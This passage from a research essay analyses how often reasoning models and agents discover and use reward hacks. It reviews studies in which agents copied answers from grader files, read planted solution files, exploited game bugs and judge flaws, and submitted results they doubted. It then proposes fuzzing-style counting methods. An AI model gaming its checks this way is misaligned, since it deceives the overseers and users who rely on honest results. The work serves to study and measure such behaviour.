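But steady accumulation of this kind wouldn't produce a jump at length five. Thaman attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks. In the first four steps, agents can check their own output, such as by counting records. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so an agent can't tell whether its honest work is good enough. Chains of simpler tasks, which have no such division, showed the same general trend at lower rates (2.3% at length five, compared with 8.1%), so accumulation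 may explain part of the rise.

Each model had only five chains of each length, so 8.1% corresponds to about five of the 65 chains. Moving the hidden check to the second step would directly test whether chain length explains the jump. If the jump moved with the check, chain length would have little to do with it.

### Harder tasks

Thaman also made each task harder while leaving the shortcuts in place. Successful honest runs then needed a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8%. Longer runs give an agent more time to come across a shortcut, but harder tasks also make honest work less likely to succeed. Both changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The hard versions also had more decoy files and tighter time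 and memory limits.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted two shortcuts in three puzzle games: a file containing the solution, and a bug in the source code. The software records when a model reads the file or exploits the bug. Five models played at five levels of difficulty, ten times at each level. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with every step up in difficulty.

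The researchers made each game harder in a different way. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, they raised the number of disks from three to seven. The shortest honest solution grows from seven moves to 127, so the model has more work and more time to find a shortcut. In the 15-puzzle, they shuffled the tiles more thoroughly. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, they cut the number of guesses from six to two. This made the honest game shorter, so longer play can't explain the rise in hacking there. Models more likely looked for another way to win because two guesses are rarely enough.

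Looking through files didn't count as a guess, so a model could still search for longer in the harder version. In one example with two guesses, though, the model read the source code before guessing. It found that the game filled in the missing letters of a short guess from the secret word, and planned to exploit this.

A training experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems and used language models with known flaws to judge its answers. Some judges accepted a reply containing only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers ran 12 pairs of training runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in whether the problems were easy or hard. In seven pairs, the model learned to exploit the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse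 never happened.

Every run had the same number of training steps and sampled the same number of answers, so the hard problems didn't get a longer search. On easy problems, exploitation stayed flat even for patterns that should have earned more than nine rewards per step at the start, while on hard problems it sometimes rose sharply for patterns that should have earned about two. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which scores each answer relative to others on the same problem, so a trick that the judge accepts scores higher when the honest answers fail. This explanation is about training, so it doesn't show what a finished model does when it gets stuck.

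### More reasoning on the same task

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) ran the most direct test of longer reasoning in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They varied the reasoning effort of six models on the same eight tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, "low" meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and "high" meant 16,000. For the other three models, they used the developers' low and high settings.

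All six models exploited the tasks more often at high effort than at low. If effort made no difference and the six results were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 64. But the error bars overlapped for three of the models, and each model had at least one task where more effort reduced exploitation. In a task where the model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, more reasoning made the Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more. The two Claude models also had their highest, or joint-highest, exploit rates with no reasoning.

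Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had considered beforehand that reasoning might reduce exploits, by giving a model that acts on instinct a chance to reconsider, or increase them, by giving a model that exploits tasks deliberately more time to work out how. The Claude results suggest that both can happen in one model, with a little reasoning preventing some impulsive exploits and further reasoning producing others.

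These tasks provide little evidence about whether longer reasoning finds more loopholes, because most of the loopholes are easy to see. In one multiple-choice task, the prompt states which wrong answer will earn the most points, so more reasoning can change whether the model chooses that answer but not whether it discovers the loophole. In the programming tasks, one test expects a wrong result, and a solution counts as an exploit only if it passes that test and all the correct ones. Longer reasoning may therefore raise the measured exploit rate by helping the model pass the correct tests.

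The effort setting is also a poor measure of how much a model searches. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) finds that changing the setting barely altered the length of two models' reasoning on arithmetic and had only modest effects on logic problems. It interprets the setting as an upper limit that models often don't reach. When higher effort does produce more tokens, an agent may or may not take more actions. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents took more actions on a software benchmark, but on a benchmark of customer-service conversations they took roughly the same number and wrote more between them. An agent that takes more actions may open more files and come across more loopholes, while one that thinks longer between the same actions has to find them by reasoning. Studies should therefore report the tokens and actions a model used as well as its effort setting.

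*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examined the internal activations of models fine-tuned partly on examples of reward hacking. Prompting the models to reason step by step, instead of answering directly, strengthened signals associated with hacking in the Llama and Falcon models, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen. Because this comparison measured internal signals rather than behaviour, it doesn't show whether reasoning made any model cheat more.

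What the model reasons about may also matter. In the earlier study, Zhao and colleagues sometimes prompted the agent to review its own search for signs of gaming. With reviews after a random 15% of steps, the hacking rate on graphics programs fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps didn't help. On the algorithmic problems, the rate was higher when the agent did a review after every visible improvement, at 64.8% instead of 44.1%. This uneven pattern could be largely noise, and it gives little reason to expect self-review to work reliably.

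### Found late or found early?

A loophole may be like a rare bug in fuzzing, so uncommon among the ideas a model generates that a short search usually misses it and a long one often finds it. Alternatively, a loophole may be easier to find than the honest solution. The model then finds it early, and whether the model uses the loophole depends on how the honest work is going.

In an example Thaman describes, o3 found an unintended strategy so early that a longer search would have added nothing. The task was to extract record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. In two calls, o3 instead listed the files in the task folder, saw an index meant for the grader and copied the answers from it.

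Roth and colleagues have better evidence for late finds. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before their first hack, and almost always hacked again afterwards. A model that has found the solution file can return to it in later games, much as a greybox fuzzer reuses a saved input. But runs prone to hacking from the start would also produce some of this repetition. The delay before the first hack is ambiguous too, because the models had lost some games by then, which may have made them more likely to look for shortcuts.

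In another experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the solution file was to find across six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among decoys. Hack rates fell as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, always used the file when told where it was and never used it when they had to look for it. They stopped cheating because they didn't find the file, not because they were reluctant to use it.

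A model can also find a loophole and reject it. In one Wordle game, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the trick with short guesses but decided it broke the rules. It then considered ordinary guesses and began investigating where the game stored the secret word.

A single scale can cover both the tricks a model finds early in training and those it finds late. Lyu and colleagues multiply the chance that the model produces a trick by the chance that the judge accepts it, then by the number of answers sampled per training step. They call the result exposure, and it is the expected number of rewards per step from that trick at the start of training. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, the trick with the highest exposure came first, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The time until exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to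 exposure, just as the wait for a rare flaw in fuzzing is inversely proportional to the chance of finding it per trial.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 types of trick the researchers tracked, so they added examples to an initial round of training to make the tricks more common. Without those examples, training would have started at fewer than 0.03 rewarded tricks per step. A trick typically needed several hundred rewards before its use rose rapidly. At that rate, this would have taken thousands of steps, but the runs lasted only 300.

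More complicated loopholes also take longer to learn. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gave a model in training a hint that revealed the answer, either directly or as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The model learned to use the direct hint within a few training steps and took longer with each added stage of calculation, but it eventually relied on every version of the hint. The study's hypothesis is that models exploit a loophole when it is easier to find than the real solution. By that reasoning, a model can take a long time to find a loophole and still find it before the real solution.

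To tell the two accounts apart for a finished model, researchers would need to record both when it first finds a loophole and when it first uses it. Roth and colleagues' planted bug would suit this, because a model has to read the source code before it can deliberately exploit the bug, and reading and exploiting leave separate traces. Written reasoning would help but would miss some cases, since Thaman found an explicit rationale in only 72% of exploits by models that show their reasoning.

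| What researchers would change or record | Rare loophole, found late | Cheap loophole, found early |
|---|---|---|
| Time of first discovery | Spread over the run | Mostly near the start |
| Larger token budget, same task | More runs find it | About as many runs find it; fewer may use it if the honest work succeeds |
| Harder honest task, same token budget | About as many runs find it | About as many runs find it, but more use it |

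If each thousand tokens gave a run an independent 1% chance of finding a rare loophole, about 10% of runs would have found it after 10,000 tokens and 63% after 100,000. For a loophole that is easy to find, the share might reach 60% within the first few thousand tokens and hardly change afterwards. Researchers could also let some runs continue after the model had solved the task honestly, to test whether loophole discovery depends on failing to solve it that way. If it depended only on the length of the search, those runs would go on finding loopholes at the same rate.

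### Rates of use and numbers of strategies

None of these studies plots the number of distinct unintended strategies against the tokens spent reasoning. Thaman sorts exploits into six categories, but mainly reports how often each model commits any of them. Roth and colleagues planted the loopholes themselves, so the number available was fixed in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking in a single rate. A single rate would hide, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never read the solution file in Roth and colleagues' main comparison but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs.

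Lyu and colleagues come closest to counting strategies, because they follow 14 types of trick separately in each run. Of the 12 main runs with any exploitation, ten had one successful trick and two had two. The judges may have had more flaws than these runs exposed, because once a trick earns reliable rewards, training makes the model produce it more often and try other things less. A tester wants each new crash to be different from the last, but rewarding a model for its score doesn't encourage it to find a second loophole while the first still works.

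Blocking each loophole as it appears would show how many more there are. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a rule, and the model exploited a different one each time. The same procedure would work with a finished model. Researchers would give it a fixed token budget, block each unintended strategy it finds, and run it again on the same task until it finds no more. Repeating this with larger budgets would produce a discovery curve for unintended strategies, with effort measured in tokens.

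## What would each curve mean for a model that thinks longer?

If a test turns up a dozen unintended strategies, a token budget 64 times larger might turn up one more or several hundred more, depending on the shape of the curve. No study has measured that shape for a reasoning model, so the implications below are inferences from software testing, and the worked examples use invented numbers. These inferences also depend on a model's reasoning being similar to a fuzzer's search, although the two differ in several ways.

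### Does a reasoning model search like a fuzzer?

Thoughts in a chain of reasoning depend on one another, unlike a blackbox fuzzer's inputs. A model can therefore build on an earlier idea to reach strategies it would never have produced in one step, which can steepen the curve late in a run. It can also keep returning to the same idea, using tokens without finding anything, which flattens the curve.

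Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, measured how often a model repeats a failure. They took wrong answers to mathematics problems, cut each one off partway, and had the model continue it 64 times. Only 3.2% of the continuations reached the right answer when the cut came where Qwen3-8B-Base was confident about its next words, compared with 15.9% when it came where the model was unsure. If a model has confidently committed to a bad approach in a long chain of reasoning, extra attempts from that point will probably add little.

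Loopholes are also harder to detect than crashes, because somebody has to recognise them. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, a 2026 paper on using language models to invent algorithms, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to write a method for scheduling cloud computing. Some of its programs looked for the functions that called them, found the ones that calculate scores, and used those to pick the best answer. The researchers noticed only when they read the code. They then discarded every program that scored above 0.015, because legitimate ones reached only about 0.01. A filter like this misses any exploit that scores below the cutoff.

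Missed loopholes lower the measured curve. If a detector catches only familiar types, the curve levels off once the model has used them all, even if the model keeps finding others. False alarms raise the curve by adding apparent finds for as long as the search runs.

Researchers can't rely on the model to point out its own exploits either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two AI judges both labelled as reward hacking. In 59% of them, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In most of the rest, the agent discussed only overfitting or how well its method would generalise.

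Another difference is that a model may give some strategies almost no probability. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 AI penetration tests on one target. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs but never reused a stolen credential. This model's discovery curve could level off while a whole class of attacks remained unused.

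The same can happen with harmless ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model generated 4,000 research ideas, but only 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Such a ceiling comes from the model and the prompt, so there may be many more ideas on the subject.

A plateau measured on one model is weak evidence about its successor, because training can move the ceiling. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, a standard form of reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 12.8% to 15.4% of attempts. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 46.7% to 40.0%, or from 14 problems to 12. Their own training method raised both figures. Training can also change how often a model cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version with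 further reinforcement learning.

Developers can fix a bug in a program, but a flawed goal usually stays unchanged, so the same loophole is still there in the next run. If the model settles for a loophole that already works, it stops looking for others and the curve flattens early. Leaving loopholes in place does help researchers estimate the total number, because those estimates depend on finding the same loopholes again, which can't happen once they are fixed.

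Finally, a model can decline to use a loophole it has found, so the curve of strategies used lies below the curve of strategies found. The gap may widen as the token budget grows if the extra tokens let the model finish the task honestly. But a model doesn't always decline when it has doubts. In 113 of the *BAITBENCH* runs, the agent questioned whether its method was valid and submitted the result anyway.

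### Twelve strategies at a million tokens

Suppose researchers give a model many separate attempts at one task, using a million tokens in total, and count 12 distinct unintended strategies. They want to know how many they would find if they doubled the total six times, to 64 million tokens.

If all strategies are equally easy to find and the test has already found 90% of them, the total is about 13. If each doubling of tokens adds two strategies, using 64 times the tokens (six doublings) brings the number found to 24. If the number found grows as the square root of tokens, it rises eightfold to 96. If it grows in proportion to tokens, it reaches 768. The table also shows what each curve implies for smaller budgets.

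| Total tokens | Saturating | Logarithmic | Square-root | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 500,000 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 million | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 million | 13 | 14 | 17 | 24 |
| 4 million | 13 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| 16 million | 13 | 20 | 48 | 192 |
| 64 million | 13 | 24 | 96 | 768 |

A single test at a million tokens can't distinguish these curves, because all four pass through 12 at that point. Knowing how the count grew during the test helps surprisingly little. At 250,000 tokens, the saturating and square-root curves are both at about six, yet the saturating curve ends at 13 and the square-root curve at 96. Chance alone typically shifts such small counts by one or two.

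Extending the test to two million tokens could probably rule out steady growth, which predicts 12 more strategies. It could not distinguish saturation, which predicts about one new strategy, from logarithmic growth, which predicts about two. At 16 million tokens, saturation still predicts one, but logarithmic growth predicts eight. If logarithmic growth is correct, the search has well under a 1% chance of finding one or none. A test of that length would therefore let the researchers tell the two curves apart, but it would use a quarter of the 64 million tokens.

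### Testing on a small budget and deploying on a large one

A developer may test a model on a million tokens and then release it to users who spend 64 million on the same kind of task. With saturation, the test will have revealed 90% of the strategies that users encounter. That share falls to half with logarithmic growth, one in eight with square-root growth, and fewer than one in sixty with steady growth.

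To catch 90% of the strategies that appear by 64 million tokens, the developer would need about 28 million tokens of testing under logarithmic growth, 52 million under square-root growth and 58 million under steady growth. Even under logarithmic growth, the slowest of the three, that is almost half of the 64 million. The missed strategies are rare in that case, though. The 12 that remain appear over 63 million tokens, so users meet a new one about every five million tokens on average.

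Developers can sometimes forecast further ahead if they know what behaviour they are looking for. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each of a set of prompts is to produce a particular behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability in the set rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, which let them forecast when a behaviour would appear in up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method could help predict when a known loophole will first appear in use, but it can't count loopholes that nobody has thought of, because it needs a target behaviour.

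All these figures assume that the deployed model makes more attempts, each as long as those in the test. If each attempt instead becomes 64 times longer, the model can build on its ideas or get stuck on them, and the test curve may no longer apply.

### Repairing loopholes as they are found

The table shows how many times the model is expected to hit an unrepaired loophole in the next million tokens if the developer repairs every loophole perfectly as soon as it turns up.

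| Testing and repair so far | Saturating | Logarithmic | Square-root | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 3.1 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 4 million | Below 0.01 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 16 million | Below 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 64 million | Below 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 12 |

With saturation, a few million tokens of testing and repair almost solve the problem. With logarithmic growth, four times as much work cuts the rate of new loopholes to a quarter, so repair is worthwhile even though the list of loopholes keeps growing. With square-root growth, the same work only halves the rate. With steady growth, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's case of infinitely many tiny flaws, repair doesn't help, and the developer would do better to change the goal or the way the task is scored.

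The table also assumes that repairing one loophole leaves the chances of the others unchanged. That is reasonable for bugs in a randomly tested program, but a model may switch to another loophole when one is blocked. Suppose it uses loophole A in 50% of runs, B in 9% and C in 1%. If it does the task honestly once A is blocked, the share of runs that use a loophole falls from 60% to 10%. If it instead switches to B and C in the same 9-to-1 ratio, B rises to 54%, C rises to 6%, and the total stays at 60%. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in training, where the model moved to a new trick each time they blocked one.

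After each repair, researchers should therefore measure the total exploit rate again as well as check that the old loophole is closed. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly recommends that studies report whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is gone. Hardening the whole environment, a defence that Thaman evaluates, may work better than repairing loopholes one at a time if it closes several at once.

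### One long run or many short ones?

If every idea were an independent draw, one run of 64 million tokens would find as many strategies as 64 runs of one million each. In practice, separate runs repeat preparatory work, and a long run may repeat earlier ideas.

How much this matters depends on the curve. Suppose every run must use 100,000 tokens to read files before it can try anything. Sixty-four separate runs use 6.4 million tokens on this reading, while a single run uses 100,000. The separate runs lose less than one strategy under logarithmic growth, about five under square-root growth, and about 76 under steady growth.

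Now suppose the long run spends three-quarters of its tokens on ideas it has already tried, so that it finds only what 16 million fresh tokens would have found. It then finds four fewer strategies under logarithmic growth, 48 fewer under square-root growth and 576 fewer under steady growth. If growth is logarithmic, developers who care only about the number of strategies therefore have little reason to worry about how they divide the tokens.

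A model that keeps a list of the strategies it has tried might repeat itself less in one long run than in many short ones. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that 300 research ideas that Claude generated independently were only as varied as 56.5 completely distinct ones. Asking for ideas in batches gave more variety, probably because Claude could see what it had already suggested.

The comparison fails if some strategies take many steps. No number of 100,000-token runs can find a loophole that requires 500,000 tokens of preparation. The short runs could then reach a real plateau while longer runs were still finding new strategies. Testers limited to short runs therefore can't infer from that plateau how much a longer run could find.

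### A certain find can hide a flat curve

As the first section explained, a high chance of finding at least one loophole doesn't mean finding many different ones. Suppose a task has three loopholes, and each run has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the easiest, 1 in 10,000 for the next and 1 in a million for the hardest.

| Independent runs | Chance that at least one run finds a loophole | Expected number of distinct loopholes |
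|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 500 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 1.64 |

Going from 100 runs to 1,000 makes finding a loophole practically certain, but it raises the expected number of distinct loopholes found by less than 0.5. Almost all the extra success comes from rediscovering the easiest loophole. If the developer closes it, the chance that 1,000 runs find anything drops to about 10%.

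A rising exploit rate is therefore no evidence that a model keeps finding new strategies. A reader could also wrongly conclude from a flat rate that the model has stopped finding them. In the twelve-strategy example, a test that recorded only whether any run exploited the task would already be at 100% for all four curves, whether the task had one more loophole to find or hundreds.

### Unseen-species estimates on language models

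Researchers have applied unseen-species estimates to language models for several years, though mostly to facts or answers. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) used methods for estimating animal populations to judge generated text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) used the Good-Turing estimate to relate false statements to facts that appear only once in a model's training data.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many mathematical theorems a model could name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the answers against reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each one appeared. GPT-4o named 702 theorems and the older GPT-3.5 named 868. But more of GPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely, so its estimated total was higher, 1,189 compared with 1,064.

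These totals are forecasts for a hundred times as many additional answers. When Li, Xin and colleagues checked their method on held-back answers, it was accurate only up to three times the original number. They chose a hundred because the forecasts stopped rising at around eighty. However, the forecasts always level off because the formula uses only the counts of theorems seen up to six, eight or ten times.

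The log-even program yields ten new flaws each time the number of trials doubles. If the search runs three times as many additional trials as it has already run, it finds 20 more flaws, and the formula predicts 19 or 20. With a hundred times as many, it finds about 67 more, but the formula predicts only 35 to 41. A method can therefore pass the check at three times the sample and still underestimate the yield of a much longer search by nearly half.

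Other studies ask how many different answers a model might give to one question. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, grouped answers with the same meaning. If k meanings appear in n answers and f₁ of them appear once, their starting formula estimates the total as

kn / (n − f₁)

Ten answers with six meanings, four of them seen once, give an estimate of ten meanings in total. If every answer is different, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues switch to a measure of how similar the answers are. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines counts and similarity in another way and finds that this helps most when there are very few answers. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) compares several estimators using a model's 15 answers to one question.

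Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, use the same idea to decide when to stop sampling answers. They use the Good-Turing formula for the chance that the next answer is new, and estimate that one more answer should reduce this chance by 2f₂/n², where f₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. Their system keeps sampling while the reduction is large enough. One of their tests used multi-step arithmetic problems, but they counted final answers rather than the strategies behind them. The rule saves effort but doesn't guarantee that every answer has been found, because the next sample may add little even when many rare answers remain.

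As in fuzzing, an estimated total applies only to the method that produced the finds. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) makes this point about its estimates of how many unique ideas a model can generate with a given prompt. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), Spangher, Ho and colleagues use Chao's formula to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their three search methods missed, but caution that the formula can't count fragments that none of the three could find. They also extrapolate how much the missing fragments would improve a prompt, using curves they assume level off.

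The closest published work, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), calculates an upper limit on the chance that an AI agent's next session reveals a kind of failure not seen before. Developers can check the limit after every session and stop testing as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit doesn't allow this, because someone who checks it repeatedly will sometimes stop when it is too low by chance.

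Their method works like a bet against the claim that at least 1% of sessions would reveal a new kind of failure. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with one dollar, gains 1% after each session without a new failure, and loses almost everything when one appears. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 dollars, however long the testing continues. If the first 302 sessions reveal no new failure, the gambler passes 20 dollars, and the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence. The full method keeps starting new bets because new failures are common early in testing and would wipe out the first bets.

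On records of real coding-agent sessions, Li, Hays and colleagues obtained upper limits on the chance of a new failure that were lower than those from Good-Turing. Their method also lets developers define a new failure as one that existing fixes would not prevent, which suits repairing loopholes as they are found. But it requires each session to start from an independently drawn task, and it doesn't count how many kinds of failure remain. A limit from short sessions would not cover much longer ones, which might fail in ways that short ones never do.

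### Counting strategies in reasoning traces

None of these studies estimates how many unintended strategies a model could find by reasoning longer. The same tools could provide such an estimate, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

Researchers would first define what counts as one strategy. They could adapt the method in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), which instructs an AI judge to group solutions to mathematics problems by mechanism rather than wording. For loopholes, the definition could name the weakness the model exploits and how the model gains from exploiting it. Copying answers from a grader's file would then be one strategy, whichever command the model used to open the file.

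They would next label each reasoning trace and record separately whether the model found, tried or submitted each strategy. This is probably the hardest step. Li, Xin and colleagues call identifying proof techniques automatically an open problem, because one proof may combine several. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) tried to group 2,000 reasoning traces by their vocabulary. The best grouping scored 0.088 on a scale where clearly separate groups usually score above 0.5, so word counts alone are unlikely to be enough. If an AI judge labels the traces, people should check a sample of its labels.

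A low rate of labelling errors can change the apparent shape of the curve. Suppose the million tokens in the example consist of 100 runs of 10,000 tokens, and the judge gives 1% of runs a wrong label that no other run shares. This adds one false strategy at a million tokens and 64 at 64 million tokens, where there are 6,400 runs. If the true count grew logarithmically to 24, the measured count would be 88, which looks much more like square-root growth.

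Once the traces are labelled, researchers could estimate the discovery probability as Lee and Böhme did, from the share of runs that contain a singleton (here, a strategy that appears in no other run). The table shows the expected numbers of singletons in the twelve-strategy example.

| Total tokens | Saturating | Logarithmic | Square-root | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
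| 4 million | 0 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 16 million | 0 | 3 | 24 | 192 |

At a million tokens, three singletons in 100 runs mean that the next run has about a 3% chance of revealing a new strategy, but they don't show whether the curve is saturating or logarithmic. By four million tokens, the two curves have distinct expected numbers of singletons, although a logarithmic search would still have none about one time in eighteen.

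Each trial should be a whole run, because counting each thought as a trial would break the assumption of independence. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that Good-Turing can fail badly on a sequence that tends to stay where it is. Suppose a model can have 10,000 equally likely ideas and writes 1,000 steps of reasoning. At each step it has a 10% chance of moving to a random idea and otherwise stays with the current one. It covers about 100 ideas, so 99% remain unseen. But it usually stays with an idea for several steps, so only about ten ideas appear in exactly one step. Good-Turing divides those ten by the 1,000 steps and estimates about a 1% chance that the next randomly drawn idea is new, when the true chance is about 99%.

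Their correction checks whether each idea appears anywhere else in the sequence, ignoring the steps on either side of it. In this example it gives a result close to 99%. It works if later steps eventually stop depending on earlier ones, which may not be true of a model that builds on its earlier results.

To learn what longer reasoning does, researchers would repeat the procedure with longer runs. They could use 100 runs each at 10,000, 40,000, 160,000 and 640,000 tokens, keeping the model, task and instructions the same, and record how many tokens each run used. The four sets would take up to 85 million tokens. Researchers could then compare the 100 longest runs with another 6,400 runs of 10,000 tokens, which would use the same total. If the longest runs found more strategies than these short ones, the model would be benefiting from building on its own ideas. If they found fewer, it would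 probably be repeating itself.
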